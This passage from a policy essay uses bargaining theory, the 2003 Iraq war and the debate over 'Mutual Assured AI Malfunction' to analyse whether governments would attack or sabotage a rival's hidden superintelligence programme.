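They give several reasons to doubt that the United States and China were racing to superintelligence. Neither country had imposed secrecy and technology controls as strict as those of the nuclear arms race. China was not talking or acting, at least in public, as if it was trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies did much of the lobbying, and they benefit if Washington thinks regulation would help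 China. Even the American government had not consistently acted as if it was in a race, since it allowed Nvidia to sell China some of its advanced H200 chips.

Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. A month earlier, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had called it the ultimate goal of AI development. China's official target of leading the world in AI by 2030 could also be read as a sign of a race. But one company's ambition is not a national programme, and a country can try to lead in useful AI products without trying to build superintelligence. American agencies have published evidence only that China has the broader aim of leading in AI.

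The absence of nuclear-style secrecy is also weak evidence, because secrecy may come late. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, American scientists began concealing their nuclear fission results only around 1940, when a bomb started to look achievable. And the public statements that reassure Rendall and colleagues would be easy to fake. A very large data centre or a stockpile of advanced chips would be harder to hide, so evidence about China's computing power should count for more than its leaders' speeches.

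China appears to be competing hard in AI, but there seems to be no public proof that its government is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that Washington is doing so. Chinese officials have more public evidence of an American race than Americans have of a Chinese one, because American leaders describe AI as a contest that only one country can win and American companies are known to be keeping some of their best models to themselves.

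## When fear of a hidden programme leads to attack

An arms race can last for decades without a war. A government will attack a rival's hidden programme only if it prefers fighting now to any agreement the two sides could reach, and war is so destructive that this should be rare. In bargaining theory, political scientists treat war as a failed negotiation and try to explain when governments choose it.

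### Why bargaining usually beats war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the losses that both sides suffer in a war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and each side would suffer losses of 10 from the fighting. The stronger state can expect 50 from war and the weaker 30, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. Fearon shows that such divisions exist under very broad conditions, so fear between states, or the growth of one of them, isn't enough to explain a war between rational states. A theory also has to explain why they can't reach a deal, and he finds two convincing reasons.

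One reason rivals go to war is that each state knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them this, and explaining its war plans would have made those plans less likely to work. AI could cause similar disagreements. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems.

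But this kind of war is more likely when a state underestimates its rival than when it overestimates it. Suppose a government is dividing 100 units with a rival that is either weak and would accept 30, or strong and would fight for anything less than 50. A war with a strong rival would leave the government with 30. If the government offers 50, it avoids war and keeps 50. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 if the rival is weak but has to fight if the rival is strong. The low offer is better on average if the chance of a strong rival is below one half. A government that underestimates its rival may therefore offer too little and end up at war, while one that overestimates its rival gives away more than it needs to.

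### Why a rising rival can't promise restraint

Fearon's other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. Overestimating a rival's hidden programme is dangerous in this case, because a state fears what its rival will be able to demand later.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whichever controls it, and each values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's, so that permanent control is worth 10. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 40 per cent chance from next year. War would cost it 2. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, so the rival can then hold it to a deal worth no more than that. Even if the rival concedes everything this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the declining state attacks.

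Both states would have done better by splitting the benefits equally for ever, which would have been worth 5 to each. The rival would gladly promise this today, but next year it would be strong enough to demand more, and no court could hold it to its word. In general the declining state attacks if

δ × w₂ − w₁ > c × (1 − δ)²,

where w₁ and w₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight it gives to next year. With the numbers above, it attacks if the rival's chance is about to rise from 40 per cent to more than about 47.

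The declining state in this model fears the peace it would have to accept once the rival is stronger, not an attack by the rival. Both sides understand each other's strength and intentions, so better intelligence would not prevent the war. The rising state could prevent it by giving up some of its new strength, and Fearon notes that European powers sometimes let others make compensating gains for this reason.

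Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a shift in power matters when it is both large and rapid. Suppose the rival's chance in the example rises from 40 to 60 per cent in four yearly steps of 5 points. The declining state's value for war then falls from 4 to 3.5 in the first year, so waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, more than the 4 from fighting now. The rival can concede enough to prevent war every year, although it ends up just as strong as it would after a sudden rise. Powell uses the approach of the Second World War to show why uncertainty is not always the problem. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, and moved towards war as they became more confident about them.

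Fearon finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks. Suppose two equal states are dividing something worth 100. Each would have a 60 per cent chance of winning it all by striking first, but would lose 10 by fighting. Striking first is therefore worth 50 to each, so only an equal division keeps the peace, and a slightly larger advantage from striking first would rule out even that. Fearon doubts that leaders are often in this position. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they did not conclude that this made war unavoidable. He thinks preventive motives are more common, but that they too usually work alongside other causes. German leaders' fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war in 1914, though they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

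These models assume that states know how power is going to change. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Wars still happen, but less often than the earlier models predict. The example shows how uncertainty can favour peace. Suppose the declining state thinks its rival has a 5 per cent chance of jumping to 60 per cent and a 95 per cent chance of reaching only 45. Waiting can then be worth about 4.08, slightly more than fighting, so the state has reason to wait. If it plans for the worst case and treats the jump as certain, it attacks.

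### A threshold for attack

A government deciding whether to attack a suspected programme can make a rough calculation. Let p be the chance that the programme exists, q the chance that an attack would stop it, L the loss if it succeeds and C the cost of attacking. Attacking pays if

p × q × L > C.

With L = 100 and C = 20, a government whose attack has an 80 per cent chance of working should attack if p is above 25 per cent. If the attack has only a 30 per cent chance of working, p has to be above 67 per cent. If the chance of working is below 20 per cent, the government should not attack even if it is certain that the programme exists.

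Secrecy can raise the suspected probability of a hidden programme (p) while lowering the effectiveness of an attack (q). Suppose an open rival has p = 10 per cent and q = 0.8, so that attacking would prevent an average loss of 8 but cause a loss of 20. If the rival becomes secretive, p might rise to 40 per cent while q falls to 0.3. Attacking would then prevent a loss of 12, which is still less than the 20 it would cause. The most dangerous case is a suspicious site whose location is known. If p is 40 per cent and q is still 0.8, attacking prevents a loss of 32, which exceeds the 20 it causes. A state therefore makes an attack more attractive if it hides what a building is for but not where it is. Hiding the building as well may prevent an attack even when suspicion is strong.

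The value of p can also be lower than it appears, because it may combine several uncertainties. Patell and Guest list three that a rival of the United States might have: whether AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage, whether America is on course to get one, and whether America would use that advantage to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival gives each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, p is 12.5 per cent. At 60 per cent each, p is about 22 per cent, still below the threshold of 25. A planner who assumes the worst on all three treats p as 100 per cent.

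The calculation also leaves out several things that would change a government's decision, including the possibility that an attack only delays a programme. If the loss of 100 is 10 a year for ever, with later years discounted as before, a three-year delay saves only 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1.

| Chance the attack works (q) | Required p if it ends the programme | Required p if it causes a three-year delay |
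|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 67% | Attack never pays |

The attacked country may also pursue its programme harder after the delay. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, warns that bombing can drive a nuclear programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly worked on uranium enrichment, which inspectors discovered a decade later.

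A government can also wait for better information. If p is 30 per cent and q is 0.8, attacking now brings an average net gain of 4. Suppose the government would learn for certain within a year whether the programme exists, and the programme could not succeed in that time. If it waited, it would attack only if the programme was real, for an average net gain of 0.3 × (80 − 20) = 18. If the delay cut q to 0.5, the gain would still be 9. Attacking now is better only if waiting would cut q below about one third, or if the programme might succeed within the year.

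### When the rival chooses whether to arm

So far p has been a fixed number, but a rival's decision to start a programme depends partly on whether it expects to be attacked. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this decision. A target state decides whether to invest in weapons that will make it stronger later. The other state sees only an imperfect signal of that decision, then either attacks or offers a division of whatever is in dispute. The target can accept the offer or fight. If peace lasts, any investment takes effect in the next period and the target can demand more.

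If the rival can see every investment in arms, there is peace. The rival would attack a target that armed whenever the resulting shift of power would harm the rival more than a war would. The target knows this, so it doesn't arm. If the rival might miss the investment, the target may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the new weapons only once it has them. The rival knows this too, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

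A simplified version without the bargaining shows how wars against innocent states arise. As before, L = 100, C = 20 and q = 0.8. The rival is assumed to detect a real programme 20 per cent of the time and never get a false alarm. The target loses 20 by arming, gains 50 if its programme survives, and loses 60 if it is attacked.

If the rival never attacked without evidence, the target would always arm. But then the rival would be sure a programme existed and would always attack, so the target would do better not to arm. Neither side can therefore settle on a predictable policy. In the only stable outcome, the target arms about 29 per cent of the time, and the rival attacks half the time when it detects nothing. The target then expects a loss of 30 whether it arms or not. When the rival detects nothing, it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a programme, which is exactly its threshold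 for attacking.

The probability that the state has a programme is 25 per cent, so three quarters of the attacks made without evidence hit a state that has none. This happens even though the rival estimates the probability correctly. Debs and Monteiro also find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. In the example, an attack certain to work would be worth making at a probability of 20 per cent, so four in five attacks without evidence would be mistaken.

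Better detection can remove the problem. If the chance of detection rises above 30 per cent, the target no longer gains from arming, even if the rival attacks only on evidence. The target then stops arming, so the rival has no reason to attack on suspicion. A chance below 50 per cent can be enough, provided that the target knows what it is and would lose enough if caught.

### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

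Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. By then Iraq had a long record of concealing weapons programmes, including a nuclear one that inspectors had missed before 1991. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted to much more biological weapons work than it had declared. United Nations inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

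In September 2002 members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, and the agencies wrote one in about three weeks. In the estimate, dated October, they stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade if left unchecked. They thought Iraq had probably stockpiled between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Most of the agencies believed Iraq had begun rebuilding its nuclear programme around the time the inspectors left. They thought it could make a bomb within a year if it bought the nuclear material abroad, but otherwise probably not until 2007 to 2009.

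The agencies acknowledged they lacked specific information on many parts of these programmes. Much of the evidence about mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence was handling him, and American analysts could not question him. He later admitted he had lied. The main new evidence for a nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement as a whole because it did not find a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive programme.

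The agencies relied on Iraq's past deceptions to fill gaps in their evidence. They stated with high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of the weapons programmes. This was a reasonable inference from 1991, but it meant that finding little evidence could not lower their estimate. Kamel had also told inspectors after he defected that Iraq had destroyed its old weapons, but that part of his account had little influence. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, and that analysts had come to demand proof that Iraq did not have them.

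The public heard an even more confident version. An unclassified paper released in October 2002 left out many of the hedges and dissents. On 7 October President George W. Bush warned that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it obtained the material. He did not give the later date that the agencies considered more likely without that material. He said America could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. Congress authorised the use of force within days.

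Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months, but the invasion began on 20 March.

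The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile the same year and abandoned its biological weapons programme by 1996. It found only small numbers of old chemical munitions and agreed that the aluminium tubes were for rockets. Saddam had hoped to rebuild his weapons after the United Nations lifted its sanctions, so the agencies had judged his intentions more accurately than his capabilities.

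The Survey Group also explained why Iraq had seemed to be hiding something. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and without proper records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Saddam also feared Iran and did not want it to know how weak he was, so he had to convince Washington that he was disarmed without convincing Tehran. Even some of his own generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. This resembles Fearon's account of private information, except that the bluff was aimed mainly at a third country.

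### Did the estimate cause the war?

The timing suggests that the October estimate served to justify a policy already well advanced. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and Bush had asked for an updated war plan in November 2001. Vice President Cheney said in August 2002 that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The agencies wrote the estimate only because senators asked for it. Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the region at the time, later wrote that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made.

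The response to the inspectors in March 2003 also suggests that the decision did not depend on the nuclear estimate. If it had, three months of inspections that found nothing should at least have led to a delay. There were some arguments against waiting. Troops were already in the Gulf, and officials who thought Iraq had fooled inspectors before expected it to do so again. But even on the agencies' own figures, Iraq was not about to acquire a nuclear weapon, so waiting for Blix to finish would have carried little nuclear risk.

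However, American agencies had suspected for years before the October estimate that Iraq kept chemical and biological weapons, and many foreign services agreed. Official inquiries found no evidence that the administration had forced analysts to change their conclusions, although Pillar and others thought the political mood had influenced them. Without the belief that Iraq had these weapons, Bush would have found it much harder to win British support or the votes of Congress. The estimate was probably not why the administration wanted to remove Saddam, but an accurate one might have made the war politically impossible.

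In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea over a secret enrichment programme, and by January 2003 it had expelled international inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The evidence of a nuclear programme was much stronger than in Iraq, but the United States did not attack. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, so the expected harm from a war was far greater.

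Officials badly underestimated that cost in Iraq. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, notes that experts overestimated the chance that Saddam was pursuing weapons of mass destruction and also failed to appreciate the dangers of removing him. In December 2002 the White House budget director suggested that the war might cost $50 to $60 billion, but by 2011 Congress had provided about $800 billion. An error of that size in the threshold calculation would raise the cost of attacking from 20 to more than 200, which exceeds the loss of 100 that the attack was meant to prevent. No estimate of Iraq's weapons could then have justified invading. Powell adds that war can also look cheap because the alternative may be to pay for deterrence indefinitely. By 2003 the United States had enforced sanctions and flown patrols over Iraq for more than a decade.

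Iraq therefore fits Debs and Monteiro's model only in part. As they predict, a powerful state acted on ambiguous evidence and attacked a much weaker one that was not arming. But in their model better detection makes war less likely, and the United States attacked while inspectors in Iraq were learning more each week. David Lake, another political scientist, puts more weight on self-deception by both governments than on a rational response to uncertainty.

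### How often states attack nuclear programmes

Iraq is one famous case. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The targets were all states without nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which attackers hit or tried to hit such targets.

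That is a small number for seven decades, and many of the attacks took place in wars that began for other reasons. In a post for Good Authority, Fuhrmann and Kreps list Allied strikes on German facilities in the Second World War, strikes on Iranian facilities during the Iran-Iraq War and the bombing of Iraq in 1991. Once two countries are at war, attacking a nuclear site brings the attacker much less additional harm. Surprise attacks in peacetime, such as Israel's on Osirak in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007, are rarer. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites, three months after American intelligence agencies had publicly said that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

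Governments have considered such attacks more often than they have carried them out. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities. They knew that the programme existed and where its main sites were. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. A State Department study had argued that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power in Asia, while an attack could have started a wider war. In terms of the threshold, p was close to 100 per cent, but L was too small and C too large. Other such cases probably remain secret, since officials who decide against an attack have little reason to reveal that they considered one.

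Fuhrmann and Kreps find that states are more likely to attack, or seriously plan to, when the two states have already fought each other, when the country building the weapons is highly autocratic, and when the two governments' foreign policies are far apart. These conditions affect how much a government fears its rival's weapons. They may also affect how it reads ambiguous evidence, so it could both give a higher estimate of a hostile state's programme and be more willing to attack it.

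Fuhrmann and Kreps find little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. They conclude that states accept substantial risks if they believe a particular rival's nuclear weapons would seriously threaten them. But the targets in their data could retaliate only with conventional, chemical or biological weapons, or through allies. The finding does not show that a government would take the same risks in attacking a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

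## Whether a state would attack an AI programme it cannot see

There is no public record of a government attacking a rival's AI programme to hold it back, so the debate over whether one would rests on theory and on comparisons with nuclear weapons. The best-known argument that governments would attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It predicts that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and that the prospect of sabotage will discourage such bids. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

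### The argument for mutual sabotage

MAIM works only if governments notice that a rival is getting close to superintelligence, fear this enough to act, and can stop the rival or at least set it back. The rival must also expect all this and hold back because of it.

A state might fear that a rival would use a superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps by finding a way around other states' nuclear weapons. It might also fear that the rival would lose control of the superintelligence, which could endanger everybody, including the rival's own allies. Promises would do little to ease these fears. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

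Advocates of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think sabotage is feasible. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe possible responses that escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

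Katzke and Futerman argued in 2024 that the beliefs used to justify an AI race also imply a high risk of war. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to stop the winner.

### Could a rival see it coming?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can follow each other's AI progress closely enough for deterrence to work. He gives four reasons in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Foreign analysts can watch chips, data centres and computing power, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for an intelligence service to follow. Many companies do the work, often at several sites, so the service has to divide its resources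 among them. Finally, spying can provoke a crisis, because an agent who gets close enough to measure a rival's model may also be able to steal it.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had not expected. But their surprise came more from inattention than from secrecy. He also thought that China's habit of publishing its models made them easier to follow. That advantage has shrunk since 2025, as several Chinese companies have stopped updating their open models.

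Poor observation can lead to two errors. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that China was racing to superintelligence. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

False alarms could be common even if monitoring was good. Suppose a rival's companies are running 20 large AI projects, and one of them is a secret bid for superintelligence. Suppose also that monitoring flags a real bid 90 per cent of the time, but flags 10 per cent of ordinary projects too. On average it will flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 ordinary projects, so about two flags in three will be false alarms. If there are 40 projects and still only one secret bid, about four flags in five will be false alarms.

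Arnold expects frightened governments to worry more about missing a real threat than about acting on a false alarm. If waiting could mean permanent domination by the rival, attacking on weak evidence may look safer. Each side also knows the other may think this way, which gives both a reason to strike first. But this argument relies on MAIM's assumption that the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy. If losing is less disastrous than that, a government can accept the risk of waiting for better evidence.

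How much time a government would have to respond is disputed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that if AI took months to years to reach superintelligence, China would probably notice and have time to respond. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could still surprise China, although AI progress has been fairly steady so far.

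Governments may also disagree about what they have seen. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior American officials still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had a bomb. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, superintelligence probably won't leave such a clear trace. People may take a long time to agree that a particular AI is superintelligent.

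Such doubt can also deter an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would be too unreliable to justify a war. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that uncertainty about the nuclear balance will encourage arms races and aggressive spying, but says it might make a first strike less tempting. A RAND paper summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says uncertainty could either increase pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

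### Red lines

A threat of sabotage works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at "intelligence recursion", where a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that governments could not monitor this line and that it comes dangerously late. If recursion quickly produced superintelligence, a rival would have very little time to detect it, decide what to do and act.

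A developer could also approach a rival's threshold for attacking in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led a growing share of the company's research during 2026, and it would be hard to say which month, if any, should have alarmed a foreign government.

If the line is moved to an earlier stage, a ban on dangerous research models would also cover many commercial ones, because a model trained to be better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve it after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this with less access than the developers have.

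Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to attack whenever a rival crosses a line if it needs the inspections to know when that happens. It could threaten something easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

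Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could start with espionage and vague warnings, and agree on inspections and clearer lines later.

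The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because Americans would know if their grid had failed, even if they argued over who was responsible and how to respond. A state might never know that a rival had begun to automate its AI research inside a data centre. Deterrence can work despite some doubt about which actions would provoke a response, but it works much less well when a state cannot tell whether its rival has taken one of them.

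Hendrycks and Khoja also object that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, not only of MAIM. They are right that states might attack by mistake even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a policy that encourages governments to prepare and threaten attacks would make mistakes more dangerous unless it also helped them see rivals' AI programmes more clearly. The case for MAIM therefore depends heavily on transparency, the part rivals would find hardest to agree on.

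MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Outsiders can see factories and large buildings more easily than algorithms. But drawing the line there would prevent advanced AI altogether, which is MIRI's aim, and governments that want AI's economic benefits are unlikely to accept it.

### Would the threat hold anyone back?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have pointed out a weakness in the threat of sabotage. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It may therefore prefer to carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

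Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. The threat of sabotage makes the project unattractive only if the chance that sabotage would destroy it is above 90 per cent. If success would be worth 1,000, the chance has to be above 99 per cent. If sabotage would only delay the project worth 100 by a year, and the state values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's, the project is still worth 90 and the threat does very little to deter the state.

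MIRI thinks sabotage would probably delay an AI programme. Developers keep earlier copies of their models and can restart interrupted training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. MIRI also reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. There were only a few games, and real leaders might be more cautious or more reckless than the players.

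To deter a determined rival, a government might have to threaten more than the project, for instance by preparing to attack other parts of the rival's economy or its armed forces. Such attacks would harm the rival more, but the threat would be harder to believe and more dangerous to carry out.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival carries on with its AI programme. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it fortified its data centres and rejected every offer of inspection, other states would also learn something about its intentions. But a company might fortify a data centre to keep out thieves, and a suspicious government could mistake this for a bid for dominance.

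### What a state would lose by coming second

James Fearon, who developed the bargaining theory of war, argues that AGI would not leave a nuclear-armed rival helpless. In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he writes that the leading state would need either a surprise attack that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Neither is likely. A surprise attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37 per cent. Backup plans would improve the odds, but the attacker still could not be sure what the odds were. The rival could also find new ways of delivering its weapons.

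Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside America's but whose nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state defending its survival will usually accept more risk than one trying to gain something, even if the other state is richer and has better technology.

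If he is right, a nuclear power has much less reason to attack a rival's AI programme. In the earlier example, an attack was worthwhile if the programme's probability was above 25 per cent. If nuclear weapons cut the loss from the rival's success from 100 to 30, that threshold rises to 83 per cent. If they cut the loss below 25, an attack is never worthwhile.

Coming second could still be harmful. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize or defend territory that its rival values but would not risk nuclear war over. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which both Beijing and Washington consider important. States that feared for their nuclear forces might also build more weapons or put them on higher alert. Hendrycks and Khoja think a superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can test either prediction, but Hendrycks and Khoja have not explained how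 an attacker could become confident of destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons.

Fearon also criticises worst-case planning directly. If analysts may credit a future AI with any power the laws of physics allow, they can always imagine a threat that nobody could defend against. The only rational policy would then be to destroy work on advanced AI everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with such power. Like the maximin rule, this way of thinking leads to extreme action whatever the evidence about the rival.

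In another essay in the collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the speed of progress or its real consequences. The collection's editors infer that a leader who thinks a rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike may attack, even if AI can never make such a strike possible. So even if Fearon's argument is correct, leaders who don't believe it may still start a war.

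Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has little influence over this, because companies seeking investment have good reason to describe AGI as world-changing.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most systematic assessment is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025). It identifies the variables that shape the pressure for preventive war, applies them to AGI and works through three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low, but higher if a state is trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than if its rivals are trying to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

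The paper builds on research on preventive war, including work by Fearon and by Debs and Monteiro. That research suggests several conditions that would make an attack more tempting, and the other writers on AI disagree about most of them.

| Condition that favours an attack | Reasons to think AGI would meet it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A large shift in power | One state could dominate the rest (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Nuclear weapons would still protect the loser (Fearon) |
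| A rapid shift | Recursion could take only months (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to absorb AGI (Mueller) |
| A lasting shift | A lead in automated research could grow (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Rivals will probably reach major milestones at nearly the same time (Vaynman and Volpe) |
| A good chance of success | Data centres are large and exposed (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Sabotage would probably only cause delay (MIRI) |
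| A low cost | Covert attacks can be cheap and hard to trace (Mueller) | An open attack could lead to nuclear war |
| No better alternative | A rival may lose hope of catching up (Hendrycks and Khoja) | It could copy or steal the leader's work (Mueller) |

Several of these conditions would have to hold at once, which supports the finding that war is unlikely. The table also helps to explain why a monopolist might be more tempted to attack than its rivals. A state that already has AGI knows it works and may have new weapons to attack with. Its rivals would have to decide on war while still unsure what they were trying to prevent. But the monopolist would also have to guess how close its rivals were to catching up, so a lagging state that hid its models might provoke an attack from the leader.

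Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the RAND study in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). He writes that an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. An inflated estimate of a rival's hidden lead is therefore not enough to cause a war. If an intelligence service doubled its estimate from six months to a year, leaders who thought the rival would gain little from the extra time would still have no reason to attack.

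Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they persuade leaders that AI will be extremely powerful, they may make a preventive attack more likely, but leaders who know nothing about it can't prepare. Advisers could explain both the technology's potential and its limits, including Fearon's argument, though a frightened leader may remember only the potential.

### Theft, sabotage and open attack

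War may be unlikely, but a government could respond to a rival's hidden lead with less harm to itself by stealing the model or the methods behind it, or by secretly disrupting the work. The invented figures below set the harm from a war with a nuclear-armed rival at 1,000.

| Action | Chance of success | Gain if it succeeds | Cost of the action, including the risk of war | Required probability that the rival has a dangerous model |
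|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 50% | 20 | 2 (0.1% risk of war) | 20% |
| Covert sabotage that causes a one-year delay | 50% | 10 | 2 (0.1% risk of war) | 40% |
| Open attack that ends the programme | 80% | 100 | 200 (20% risk of war) | Never pays |

On these figures, a government should never attack openly, even if certain that the model exists, but it may be willing to steal or sabotage on moderate suspicion. An inflated estimate could therefore cause many small hostile acts without causing a war. But if the chance of such acts escalating to war rose from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, neither theft nor covert sabotage would be worth the risk.

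Mueller explains that good defences discourage an attacker mainly when it would lose a lot by failing. An attacker with almost nothing to lose may try even when it will probably fail. The threat of retaliation also does little to deter an attacker that expects to remain anonymous. However, acts that are easy to conceal usually do less damage, and a small clash can grow into a larger one.

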